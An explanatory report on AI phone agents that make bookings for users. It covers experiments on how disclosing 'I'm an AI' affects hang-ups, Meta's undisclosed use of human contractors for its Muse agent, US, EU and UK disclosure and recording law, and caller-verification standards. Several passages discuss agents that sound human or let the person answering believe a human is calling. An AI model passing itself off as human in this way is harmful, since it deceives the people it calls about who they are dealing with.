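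People cooperated 46 per cent of the time with real bots and 41 per cent with real humans. But those who believed they were playing with a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whatever the partner really was, which was enough to cancel the bots' advantage. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the first round, but it was by the second and lasted through all 50. The bots' algorithm may have reduced cooperation further, because it lowered its target payoff when people defected and then became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Telling 190 other players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human had almost no effect.

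The game did not use voice, and Tom has no comparable temptation to defect when he takes a booking. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues limit their result to one kind of disclosure and one kind of cooperation. The study's strength is that it separates the label "bot" from the bot's behaviour, which is much harder to do on the phone.

### Offering loads to truck drivers

The closest match to an errand call is a Chinese freight experiment reported in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026). A voice bot from YunYou Freight, a truck-sharing platform, phoned 11,000 drivers, using one of six randomly assigned scripts for each. The bot asked whether the driver still ran a certain route, described a load and checked that the truck was empty. Like a booking, the call was short and routine, and it offered the listener business. The calls date from 2022 or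 earlier, so the bot was much cruder than today's agents.

In the plain disclosure script, the bot introduced itself as "an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics". Other scripts added interjections such as "well" and "super", or fillers such as "that, uh". The online appendix by Xu and colleagues lists the effect of each script in percentage points, compared with a bot that did none of these things. About 85 per cent of drivers responded to that baseline bot.

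| Script | Drivers who responded | Drivers inclined to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure alone made about one in nine drivers hang up at the start of the call, but it had no detectable effect on how many were inclined to take the load. The margin of error allows for a real drop of about two percentage points. Perhaps most of the drivers who hung up would have turned the load down anyway. If so, counting hang-ups on calls for errands would overstate how many bookings are lost because of disclosure.

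*Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an account from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, concludes that a human-sounding bot does about as well with disclosure as without. That is right for the last column but overstates how well the disclosing bot did in the column before it. Among bots with both interjections and fillers, the one that disclosed got about five and a half points fewer responses.

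In the sample scripts, the bot followed its disclosure immediately with "I am the dispatcher from YunYou Logistics," which sounds like a person's job. A clearer disclosure might have had a larger negative effect. The fillers may also have worked partly by persuading some drivers that they had misheard and were talking to a human. Xu and colleagues suggest that the fillers raised trust, and they point out that drivers told the human-sounding bot more. But critics of Duplex's "um" objected to trust based on a mistake about the caller.

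Drivers had also signed up with YunYou and knew its name. Tom has no such relationship with Ruth's agent, so he might be warier.

### Calls that people expect

People refuse to talk to an AI that discloses what it is much less often when they are waiting for the call and want something from it. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 67,056 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer called Anna, or a choice between them. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would review the interview and make the decision. Only 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, while 7 per cent had technical trouble.

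The AI's interviews led to job offers for 9.73 per cent of applicants, compared with 8.70 per cent for human interviewers. Applicants rated the two about equally, although they found the AI less natural. Of those who could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI. This result may be biased, because applicants who didn't choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked before asking them to decide. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive than those hired after human interviews.

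Every AI interview included disclosure, so the experiment compares an AI that identifies itself with a human and can't isolate the effect of disclosure. It does show that an AI that identifies itself can do a long phone task well with people who have a reason to stay on the line. Applicants have a stronger reason than Tom, who loses only one table booking if he hangs up. Anna's promise that a human would make the decision may also have helped.

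Results in health care are similar. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which uses the developer's own figures, reports that patients refused to engage with an AI agent less than 3 per cent of the time in the primary-care call centres of WellSpan, an American health system. The agent handled more than half of all appointments scheduled by phone. Another programme phoned 11,000 patients with normal mammogram results. It reached 5,019 and completed the conversation with 2,734, a little over half of those reached. The figures don't separate people who objected to the AI from those who were busy or had heard all they needed.

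In *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025), an AI phoned 104 members of an American survey panel. The introduction told them that they were speaking to an AI and let them end the call. In the April 2025 round, 70 people picked up, of whom 29 (41 per cent) hung up during the introduction and 30 finished the survey. This was a receptive group, since all of them had chosen phone surveys, had completed one before and hadn't opted out of automated ones.

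There was no human caller for comparison, and people hang up on human interviewers too. Comparing the two rounds is more useful. In March, 42 per cent of those who picked up got past the introduction. In April, after the developers had reduced the AI's stutters, delays and long silences, 59 per cent did. The AI still disclosed that it was an AI in April, so some people in March may have dropped out because of the poor voice. However, the sample was small, and the April calls were made on weekdays rather than at a weekend.

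### What else the opening line says

These experiments mostly compare disclosure with no disclosure, or a self-disclosed AI caller with a human one. A company writing an opening line would benefit more from knowing which honest wording leads the fewest people to hang up.

Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a related experiment, *Justification for AI Use*, in which an AI phones 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. The AI gives half of them its name and the purpose of the call. For the other half, it adds a sentence explaining why an AI is calling, for example that the customer will get an earlier appointment. The outcomes include appointments made and calls that end within a minute. The registry entry lists no results.

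Two details of the plan could make those results hard to interpret. It is unclear from the entry whether the shorter introduction mentions AI. If it doesn't, the longer one adds both a disclosure and a reason, and the two effects could cancel out. Under the plan, everyone due for a call on the same day also gets the same introduction, so a difference between days, such as a busy Monday, could be mistaken for an effect of the wording.

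A British experiment on text chat suggests that an AI's stated purpose can matter as well as its label. In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compared a plain "AI-generated" label with a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade, and found that disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. A booking agent's purpose should work in its favour, because restaurants want bookings. It may therefore do better to state its purpose together with the disclosure, before the person answering decides that this is a sales call. No published experiment appears to have tested this on restaurants yet.

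### Meta's unannounced humans

A Meta employee who tried to reach his insurer through Muse, the company's personal AI agent, wrote that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI" (Paul, 2026, Reuters, *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*). Meta's employees began testing phone calls through Muse in August 2026, and the company expanded the feature to more users on 16 September.

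To get round this, Meta switched on "human agent calls" for half of its employees. Muse could now pass a request to a call-centre contractor, who phoned the business and handled the errand. Employees who didn't want this had to join an opt-out group. The internal announcement, which Koebler quotes, mentioned the "trained human agent", but it evidently didn't reach every tester in time.

A vice-president in Meta's Superintelligence Labs wrote in a post that human callers had a success rate of 95 to 98 per cent and that the AI's rate was "lower". She gave no figure for the AI, and the reports don't include the number of calls Meta counted or its definition of success. The human rate suggests that the errands were nearly always possible.

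Employees objected mainly on privacy grounds. One warned that Meta was one bug away from leaking unnecessary information to the contractors who made the calls. Meta answered that the contractors were extensively trained in keeping data safe, and an employee replied that training was not a security mechanism. The objection was stronger because Meta had advertised a separate virtual machine for each user's agent and secure password storage when it launched Muse, which gave users good reason to think that only software handled their requests. Another employee had asked Muse to negotiate his cable bill and learned from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference during the call.

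The vice-president announced that Meta had withdrawn the feature for now, apologised to him and said the contractor would not work for the company again. A spokesman told Reuters that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that any release would come with proper disclosures.

The contractors solved one problem, since insurance clerks who assumed the caller was human were now right. But the pressure to avoid hang-ups had led to a different failure of disclosure, in which users weren't told that a human was making their calls. This failure may matter more, because the contractor learns the user's name, his business and perhaps his diagnosis.

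People behave differently when they know that humans are involved. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment and an online experiment with a customer-service chatbot that passed difficult requests to employees. Customers who knew about the employees wrote to the bot more as they would to a person, because they cared what impression they made. The bot could then handle fewer requests by itself, so the employees had more work. Muse's users might likewise have reworded a request, or made an embarrassing call themselves, if they had known that humans were involved. The experiments also show that openness about human helpers can cost a company money, which gives it a second reason to keep quiet about them.

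Meta could have kept the contractors and avoided most of the trouble by asking users before a person took over a failed AI call. If an insurer hangs up, Muse could tell the user, offer a human caller, and list what that person would see. One employee asked for something similar, pleading with the company to at least make human calls a user preference.

### Why people hang up

People might respond less favourably to a caller that says it is AI because they dislike dealing with AI, doubt that it can do the job, or suspect a scam. The right remedy depends on which of these reasons applies.

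The best evidence for dislike is the prisoner's dilemma game. Fraud wasn't a concern there, and players had 50 rounds to see how well their partner played, but they still cooperated less with anything labelled a bot. They may simply have felt less guilty about letting a machine down, though. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in a Chinese lender's debt-collection calls. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on an AI than on a human, but 21 percentage points fewer promised the AI they would pay, and those who did promise broke their word more often. The study compared AI callers with human ones, not disclosure with silence, and people's reluctance to pay debts may limit how far the results apply to other calls. Still, a receptionist who tells Ruth's agent that she'll ring back may feel less bound by it than if she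 had told Ruth.

Doubts about competence fit the results of the sales experiment, in which customers rated the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and those with experience of AI minded it less. They also fit the behavior of the survey panel, whose members stayed on the line longer once the AI stopped stuttering. This is the most hopeful explanation for the makers of agents, because the doubts should gradually fade as agents improve. But customers rated the disclosed sales bot lower even though it was already good at its job.

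Fear of fraud could explain why people accept AI calls they expect and hang up on those they don't. In *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, a British focus group discussed automated calls after eye surgery. One participant's usual response to a machine speaking English was "I just put the phone down", and the group's awareness of scams suggested that such calls need strong verification. Listening carefully offers little protection, since people in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) who heard 16 clips from simulated scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. An honest agent may therefore be at a disadvantage, because "I'm an AI" reminds people of robocalls, while a scammer's bot doesn't disclose that it is an AI. However, the people who expected a call also had more to gain from it, so their patience doesn't prove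 that fear of fraud explains the difference.

A trial with restaurants could separate the three explanations for hang-ups. In every call, the same agent would request the same kind of booking and disclose that it is AI. Some restaurants could verify the caller, for instance through a number they already trust, which should reduce hang-ups only if staff fear fraud. Others would hear a short assurance that the agent can handle questions and changes, which should help only if staff doubt its competence. The timing of hang-ups would also help, because staff who hang up at the word "AI" haven't yet heard the agent make a mistake, but those who have had to repeat the date three times probably have.

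Researchers could also have human callers introduce themselves as AIs, as in the game. If staff hung up more often than when the same people called openly as humans, the difference would come from the label and not from the software's performance. This would deceive the staff, so an ethics board might reasonably refuse. Researchers would in any case need to ask staff afterwards why they hung up, because an insurance clerk may have nothing against AI and be following a company rule about whom she can discuss an account with.

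If the main cause turns out to be fear of fraud, the remedy is a caller that Tom can check. If it is doubt about the agent's ability, the remedy is a more capable agent. A human caller would be the best way to get the booking only if the main cause is dislike of AI callers, and in that case Ruth should know who is calling for her.

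## What the law requires an AI caller to say

Since August 2026, the European Union has required AI agents to identify themselves as AI when they phone people. In most of the United States, no statute clearly requires this for a restaurant booking, because state legislators were thinking of calls between a company's bot and a customer. Older laws on robocalls and recording cover some of what the newer laws miss, partly by accident.

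### The state statutes

California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), a law firm's note to businesses, describes it as the first of its kind in the country. It applies to anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, they break the law only if they hide the bot's nature, intend to deceive the other person about the content of the message, and do so to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability.

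Ruth's agent would meet almost none of these conditions. The statute defines a bot as an automated online account, and a phone call isn't online in the ordinary sense. Even if the agent booked through the restaurant's web chat, the content of its message, a request for a table for four on Friday, would be true. SB 1001 is much better suited to a bot that poses as a customer to sell face cream than to one that books dinner without disclosing that it's a bot. The act also sets no penalty of its own, so prosecutors have to use California's general law against unfair competition, which allows up to $2,500 per violation.

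A bill to rewrite SB 1001 would probably not have helped Tom either. The California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025) defined "online" as public websites, web applications and digital applications, a definition that doesn't naturally include a restaurant's telephone. The bill passed the state Assembly but stalled in a Senate committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

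In most cases, Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI only when someone asks. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the state's 2024 act also applied this duty to dealings between businesses. The legislature narrowed it to consumer transactions a year later. Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), a "supplier" that uses generative AI to interact with an individual in connection with a consumer transaction must disclose the AI if the individual asks a clear and unambiguous question about it. "Are you a robot?" would probably count.

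It is hard to tell whether the narrower version covers Ruth's call, because it is unclear who the supplier is. The duty is owed to an "individual", which Tom is, and dinner for four is plausibly a consumer transaction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) summarises the definition of a supplier as any seller or other person that engages in consumer transactions, whether or not it deals directly with the consumer. A company that sells Ruth a calling agent engages in consumer transactions, so Tom's lawyer could argue that the company must make the agent answer him honestly.

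The company's lawyer could reply that the definition of generative AI in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* describes a system designed to simulate human conversation "with a consumer", which suggests legislators pictured the consumer as the person hearing the AI. This argument isn't decisive, because Ruth's agent also talks to Ruth. No court appears to have settled the point.

In Utah, only people in regulated occupations, such as dentists, must disclose their use of AI without being asked, and only in "high-risk" interactions. These include those in which the AI collects health, financial or biometric data, or gives personal advice that someone might rely on for an important decision. In a spoken conversation, the disclosure must be spoken at the start. So a Utah dentist whose AI takes Ruth's medical history by phone must make sure she knows it is an AI, but the rule doesn't apply when Ruth's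 AI gives the same history to the dentist's receptionist.

The Utah Legislature (2025) also included a safe harbour that protects a company from enforcement if its AI discloses that it is an AI at the start of the interaction and throughout it. Otherwise, the state's consumer protection division can fine the company up to $2,500 per violation. A company unsure whether it counts as a supplier can therefore avoid having to decide by having its agent make these disclosures on every call.

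Maine's act of 2025 comes closer to a general duty of proactive disclosure. The Maine Legislature (2025) barred anyone from using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade with consumers in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think they were dealing with a human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. Nobody has to prove intent to mislead. CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*, a compliance firm's guide, explains that the act covers voice as well as text, has applied since 23 September 2025, and carries penalties of up to $1,000. But Tom isn't a consumer when he takes bookings at work, so Ruth's agent can let him think it is human without breaking this law.

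Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was broader as written. It required companies to disclose an AI system intended to interact with consumers, unless a reasonable person would find its nature obvious. It defined a consumer as an individual who lives in Colorado, so a waiter in Denver would have qualified. But the legislature postponed the act to 30 June 2026, and a replacement was under discussion before that date. The 2024 wording therefore shows how a state could protect Tom, but it is weaker evidence of what the law requires of a caller in Denver today.

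### A customer's bot on a business's phone

The Maine bill aimed to make companies tell customers when they were communicating with a non-human system, according to Maine House Democrats' *Committee advances Kuhn bill to protect Maine consumers*. This made sense when companies had nearly all the bots. Maine's law protects Ruth if she calls the restaurant herself and an AI answers, but it doesn't protect Tom if Ruth's AI calls him, even though he can just as easily mistake the AI for a person.

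A business can protect itself by training its staff, blocking numbers or refusing bookings by phone, and one could defend the difference on that basis. But the owner makes those decisions, and Tom can't. Many of the businesses that agents call are also very small, and a hairdresser who works alone has no legal department to write a policy on bots.

A better reason for caution is that a badly drafted extension could punish the wrong person. SB 1001 applies to "any person" who uses a bot. If California extended that wording to phone calls and dropped the intent requirement, Ruth could be liable for an opening line that a company wrote and she never heard. It makes more sense to put the duty on the company that runs the agent.

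General consumer law might also cover the worst cases. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices in commerce, and has long treated small businesses as consumers for this purpose. An agent that told Tom it was human to get a better deal might give the commission a case. The case would be much weaker if an agent booked a dinner without saying it was an AI, partly because the deception has to matter to the other party's decision. In the United States, what an agent says at the start of a booking call therefore depends mostly on company policy, which the company can change at any time.

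### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, protects any human being who interacts directly with an AI system, whether they are buying or selling. It requires the system's "provider" to design it so that people learn they are interacting with an AI. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name.

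The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to synthetic sound and images, but it gave them no extra time to meet this duty. A person on a call can't hear the marks, so they don't replace telling the person.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how it interprets the article in *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. The guidelines cover agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or buy things. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, both to the person who gave it the task and to the other people it deals with. The Commission says these include people who represent or act for a company, so Tom is covered. If a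 provider can't tell in advance whether a human will answer, it should have the agent disclose this information whenever one reasonably might.

The requirement to disclose whom the agent is acting for has a weaker legal basis than the requirement to disclose that it is an AI. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission derives the requirement to disclose whom the agent represents from the need to show who delegated the task and who is accountable for it. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission also doesn't say whether Ruth's agent could say it is calling for "a customer" if she only wants the price of a haircut and would rather not give her name.

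Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent on the phone should begin with an explicit spoken statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone can support the statement but not replace it, so the robotic buzz that Schneier and Raghavan proposed wouldn't be enough by itself. Neither would a notice in the terms of use or a vague reference to an "assistant". Grok Bot's contractual line, which identifies the caller as a virtual assistant, probably wouldn't meet the guidelines.

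One clear notice is usually enough for each person, but a colleague who takes over the call needs a new one. The Commission expects reminders in longer or riskier conversations, such as those about insurance, health or complaints. An agent that spends 25 minutes negotiating a bill with three representatives would have to tell each of them that it is an AI, and perhaps repeat this if one seemed confused. It must also disclose this whenever someone asks whether it is a person or an AI, and the guidelines make no exception for people who ask as a joke.

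Providers don't have to disclose an AI that is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The Commission wants to limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers or a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A natural-sounding voice and an audience that may include children or older people both count against obviousness. General awareness that AI callers exist isn't enough either. Even if half of Tom's callers were AIs, a provider would struggle to show that he could tell which ones were.

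Article 50(1) binds only the provider, so Ruth has no duty under it. The provider must keep people informed whoever uses the system, even if the use is private. A company that let her turn off the opening line would therefore be taking a serious legal risk. Providers outside the EU are bound too if people use their system's output in the EU, except where that use is incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised. That exception might cover an American visitor who gets a US-only agent to call a hotel in Munich.

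The rule is also sensible for Maya, who types her side of the conversation, because the Commission excludes tools that merely help one human communicate with another. It also excludes AI text that a human properly reviews and sends as the main speaker. But the Commission warns that the duty to disclose still applies when a human merely could step in, so Ruth's live transcript and "take over" button would not exempt her agent.

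The fine for breaking the rule can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Tom could complain to the responsible authority. If the same company makes both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, as Google does with Gemini, that authority is the Commission's AI Office.

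### When an AI call is a robocall

The American law that most restricts AI callers is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, which Congress wrote to stop unwanted automated calls. It requires callers to get the prior express consent of the person called before using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" on certain lines. According to the text on the government's GovInfo site, these include emergency lines, patients' rooms in hospitals, mobile phones and, with some exceptions, home phones.

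In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, unanimously decided that AI voices are artificial because no person is speaking. A few weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to stay home. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), covers more than political impersonation. The FCC refused to make an exception for technology claimed to be equivalent to a live agent, so an AI that can answer questions fluently still uses an artificial voice.

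However, ordinary business landlines aren't on the list. Ruth's agent can call the restaurant's landline without consent, and it can call a dental surgery's main number, though not its emergency line. The act protects mobile numbers even when their owners use them for business, so each call an agent makes to a plumber's mobile for a quote may be a robocall.

In 1992 the FCC took the view that people who knowingly give out a phone number, as a plumber does by painting it on his van, invite calls to it unless they say otherwise. It is uncertain whether that invitation covers calls from a stranger's AI. Under the US Code (1999), the person called can sue for at least $500 per violation, and a court can triple the amount if the caller broke the law knowingly. The financial risk is small for one call but large for a company that makes millions of them. This is probably why Grok Bot's terms allow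 calls only to people who have agreed to hear from the user.

Those terms also make the user the "caller of record", but a contract between Ruth and the company doesn't determine who made the call if the plumber sues. In a 2015 order, the FCC looked at who took the steps to place a call or send a text. It treated one messaging app as the sender because the app contacted people largely by itself, and the users of another as the senders because they chose the recipients and pressed send. By that reasoning, Ruth makes the call if she picks the plumber and approves the call. The company has a weaker case that she is the caller if its agent searches for plumbers and decides which ones to ring.

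Federal rules also require an artificial-voice message to begin by identifying the business, individual or other entity responsible for the call. They don't require it to mention the technology. "I'm calling for Ruth Jones" might therefore comply, but "I'm an AI" alone would not. The rule refers to "all" artificial-voice messages without listing particular phone lines, which suggests that it covers Tom's landline. However, the FCC's ruling describes the requirements as applying to calls to consumers.

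In August 2024 the FCC proposed a new requirement that callers using an AI-generated voice disclose this at the beginning of each call. It also asked whether a special tone would help. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the second FCC document with that title, defined an "AI-generated call" as an outgoing call or text that uses computational technology, including large language models, to produce a voice or text for the person called. This definition would have excluded AI systems that only answer incoming calls.

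The FCC's proposal included an exemption from both the consent and identification rules for artificial-voice calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities, provided the calls contained no advertising. These calls fit awkwardly in the existing category. Maya chooses every word she says, but because her device produces an artificial voice, a call to a friend's mobile could technically need the same consent as a robocall. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, made a similar distinction in its *APA Comments*, which asked for consent and disclosure when the AI converses or copies someone's voice, but not for assistive devices.

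Comments closed in October 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. In September 2026 the FCC asked for comments on a petition from the advocacy group Club for Growth to allow political robocalls to mobile phones without consent, including calls with AI voices. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, urged the public to oppose the petition. The FCC was still considering it in early October, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The law firm Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* describes a separate FCC proposal to repeal several older rules for telemarketers. Neither proposal concerns restaurant bookings, but they make a new FCC disclosure requirement look unlikely soon.

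Even the 2024 ruling became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts hearing TCPA lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the act. A judge could now decide that a conversational AI is different from the machines Congress had in mind in 1991. But a federal appeals court had already described an artificial voice as including a human-like sound that AI produces, which gives the FCC's reading some support.

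States have robocall laws too. In California, a caller using an "automatic dialing-announcing device" must first have a natural, unrecorded voice introduce the call and ask for consent, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. The law concerns devices that play prerecorded messages, so it may not cover Ruth's agent, which composes its replies during the call. If it did, a human would have to start every call, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Indiana and Minnesota have similar laws that also mention synthesised voices. Both are among the five states where Gemini Tasks makes no calls, and these laws may well be the reason.

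### Who may record the call

Recording law gives Tom more protection in California than any bot-disclosure statute does. Federal law and most states allow a person to record a call if one party consents, and that party can be the person recording. California and several other states, including Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. In California, a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording. The content doesn't have to be secret, so a dinner booking could qualify.

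California has a stricter rule for calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone. Recording one without everyone's consent is illegal even if the conversation isn't confidential, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2021 that this applies to the people on the call as well as to eavesdroppers. Gemini on a Pixel phone calls from the user's own mobile number, so Google can't defend a recording by arguing that a booking is too trivial to be confidential. Tom could sue for $5,000 per violation without proving that the recording harmed him.

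A company can usually get consent by announcing the recording at the start of the call, since a person who hears the notice and keeps talking has accepted it. Duplex's opening line included a recording notice for this reason, even when it said little else. The notice has to come before the conversation begins. A company also can't safely limit the notice to calls within California. In 2006 the state's Supreme Court applied California law to calls between clients in California and brokers in Georgia, where only one party had to consent.

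A company can also keep what Tom says by having software transcribe the call. In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers who phoned Verizon, Hulu and GoDaddy sued Google because its AI had transcribed their conversations as they happened and suggested replies to the human representatives. They relied on California's wiretapping statute, which forbids an outsider from listening in without everyone's consent. Google argued that it was only a tool of the companies the customers had called, like a tape recorder, and therefore not an outsider.

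In February 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. In her view, the customers had to show only that Google was capable of using the conversations for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models, not that it had done so. The decision was preliminary, and other judges in California have required evidence of actual use.

In *Ambriz*, the AI worked for the business, but Ruth's agent works for the customer and does the talking itself. The company that makes the agent could argue that the company is a party to the conversation and so can't be eavesdropping. But companies also often describe their agents as tools acting for the user, and if Ruth is the real party, the company looks more like the outsider in *Ambriz*. Courts haven't clearly resolved this for calling agents. If the company could use Tom's words to train its models, a notice that mentions only "recording" may also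 tell him too little.

European data protection law applies regardless of who counts as a party to the call. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, a recording of Tom's voice is personal data, and so is a transcript that can be linked to him. The company needs a legal basis for keeping either one, and it must tell Tom who it is, why it wants the data and how long it will keep it. The practical way to do this is with a short spoken notice that points to a fuller one online. His voice becomes specially protected biometric data only if the company processes it to identify him.

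The GDPR doesn't apply to Ruth's purely personal activities, so she can read the transcript at home without sending Tom a privacy notice. The company that provides the service can't use her exemption. Disclosing the AI under Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't satisfy the GDPR, because the two laws require different information.

In Germany, recording someone's private spoken words without permission is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. German data protection authorities generally expect an active "yes" before a company records a call, so treating silence after a notice as consent is risky. Transcribing a call live without storing audio may fall outside this offence, which concerns sound recordings, but the GDPR still applies.

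### The same booking in four places

Suppose Ruth's agent calls a restaurant's landline to book dinner for four. Ruth is in the same state or country as the restaurant, and the agent's provider officially offers it there.

| Restaurant in | Must the agent volunteer that it is an AI? | Must it admit this if Tom asks? | Can the company record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No; SB 1001 covers online bots | No specific duty | With everyone's consent, if the call is confidential or involves a mobile or cordless phone |
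| Utah | No | Arguably, if the company counts as a supplier | Yes; one party's consent is enough |
| Maine | No; Tom isn't a consumer | No specific duty | Yes; one party's consent is enough |
| Germany | Yes, and for whom it is calling | Yes | Only with Tom's permission, and with a privacy notice |

In the three American states, the federal rule on artificial voices may also require the agent to say who is responsible for the call. If the restaurant's number were a mobile, the agent would need prior consent to call it.

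A company could use one full opening line for all four restaurants. In Germany it would have to turn the recording notice into a question and continue without recording if Tom said no. This would add a few seconds to each call. Writing a separate line for each state would save very little, and the company would have to keep checking which laws had changed.

### Federal override and the British regulators

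Some federal officials have tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so Utah's and Maine's rules remain law unless Congress or a court overrides them.

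A federal standard could help Tom if it protected anyone an AI calls. But it could instead cover only what developers publish about their models, and remove state duties without replacing them with any rule about phone calls.

Britain has no equivalent of Article 50, so its regulators are relying on broader laws. When Meta launched Muse there in November 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, announced that the company had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) doesn't announce a formal investigation. Before the launch, the ICO had told Meta that both users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. On a plain reading, that includes a waiter whose words end up in someone else's transcript.

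Meta revised Muse's terms of use after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, which didn't publish details of the changed clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority warned technology firms to check whether their agents provide regulated services such as financial advice or payments. The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports that a firm can't avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider. That warning could matter for an agent that pays a deposit or negotiates an insurance policy, but it wouldn't require the agent to say it is an AI.

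## How businesses recognise and refuse AI agents

Even where the law requires an agent to say that it is an AI and whom it is calling for, the person who answers can't check either claim just by listening. They can usually believe a caller who says it is an AI, because few people would gain anything by pretending to be one. But a fraudster has good reason to say "I'm calling from Google for Ruth Jones", because it makes a caller more welcome.

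At worst, a false booking leaves the restaurant with an empty table. But a dental surgery that moves Ruth's appointment for a stranger reveals that she is a patient and when she will be out. The receptionist could hang up and ring Ruth on the number on file, which is a good check but takes up the time of both people the agent was supposed to help. Machine-readable identification would let the phone network or the website check instead.

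### Checking a phone call

For decades, phone networks passed on whatever caller ID the caller's equipment supplied. American networks now use the STIR/SHAKEN standards, which add a digital signature to the call. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

1. Ruth's agent places a call, and the phone company that carries it checks what it knows about the customer and the number.
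2. That company signs a short record of the calling number, the number called, the time and a grade. An A means it knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network.
3. The restaurant's phone company checks the signature, which fails if anyone has altered the number on the way.
4. It can then show Tom a "verified" mark, or use the grade to help decide whether the call is spam.

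The grade applies to the number, not the voice, so a fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way can get an A. A call from Ruth's mobile gets the same grade whether she or Gemini is talking. Older telephone equipment also drops the signature, so a restaurant with a landline may never receive it. Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, decided in 2024 not to introduce such a system for the time being.

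An operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, could instead make every call from numbers registered in its own name. A vetting firm would confirm that the numbers belong to the operator, and an extension of STIR/SHAKEN called Rich Call Data could then add a signed company name and a reason for the call. Tom would see "Acme AI assistant" before he picked up, but he would still have to take Acme's word that the assistant was calling for Ruth. If the agent called from Ruth's own number, the dental surgery could match it to her file but couldn't tell that a company's software was calling. The temporary numbers that Grok Bot used at first were little help in identifying either the customer or the operator.

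### Signing in to a website

On the web, a browser identifies itself with a line of text called the User-Agent string. Any program can send any name, so the string is weak evidence of identity, like a spoken introduction. Web Bot Auth, a standard that the internet company Cloudflare proposed in 2025, adds a signature. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its website and keeps the matching private key secret. Each request from the agent carries a signature, an expiry time and a pointer to the public key. The booking site fetches the key, checks the signature, and decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down or turn it away. A copied signature soon becomes useless because it expires.

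This proves that the request came from someone with the operator's key. It doesn't identify the user or show that she asked for anything.

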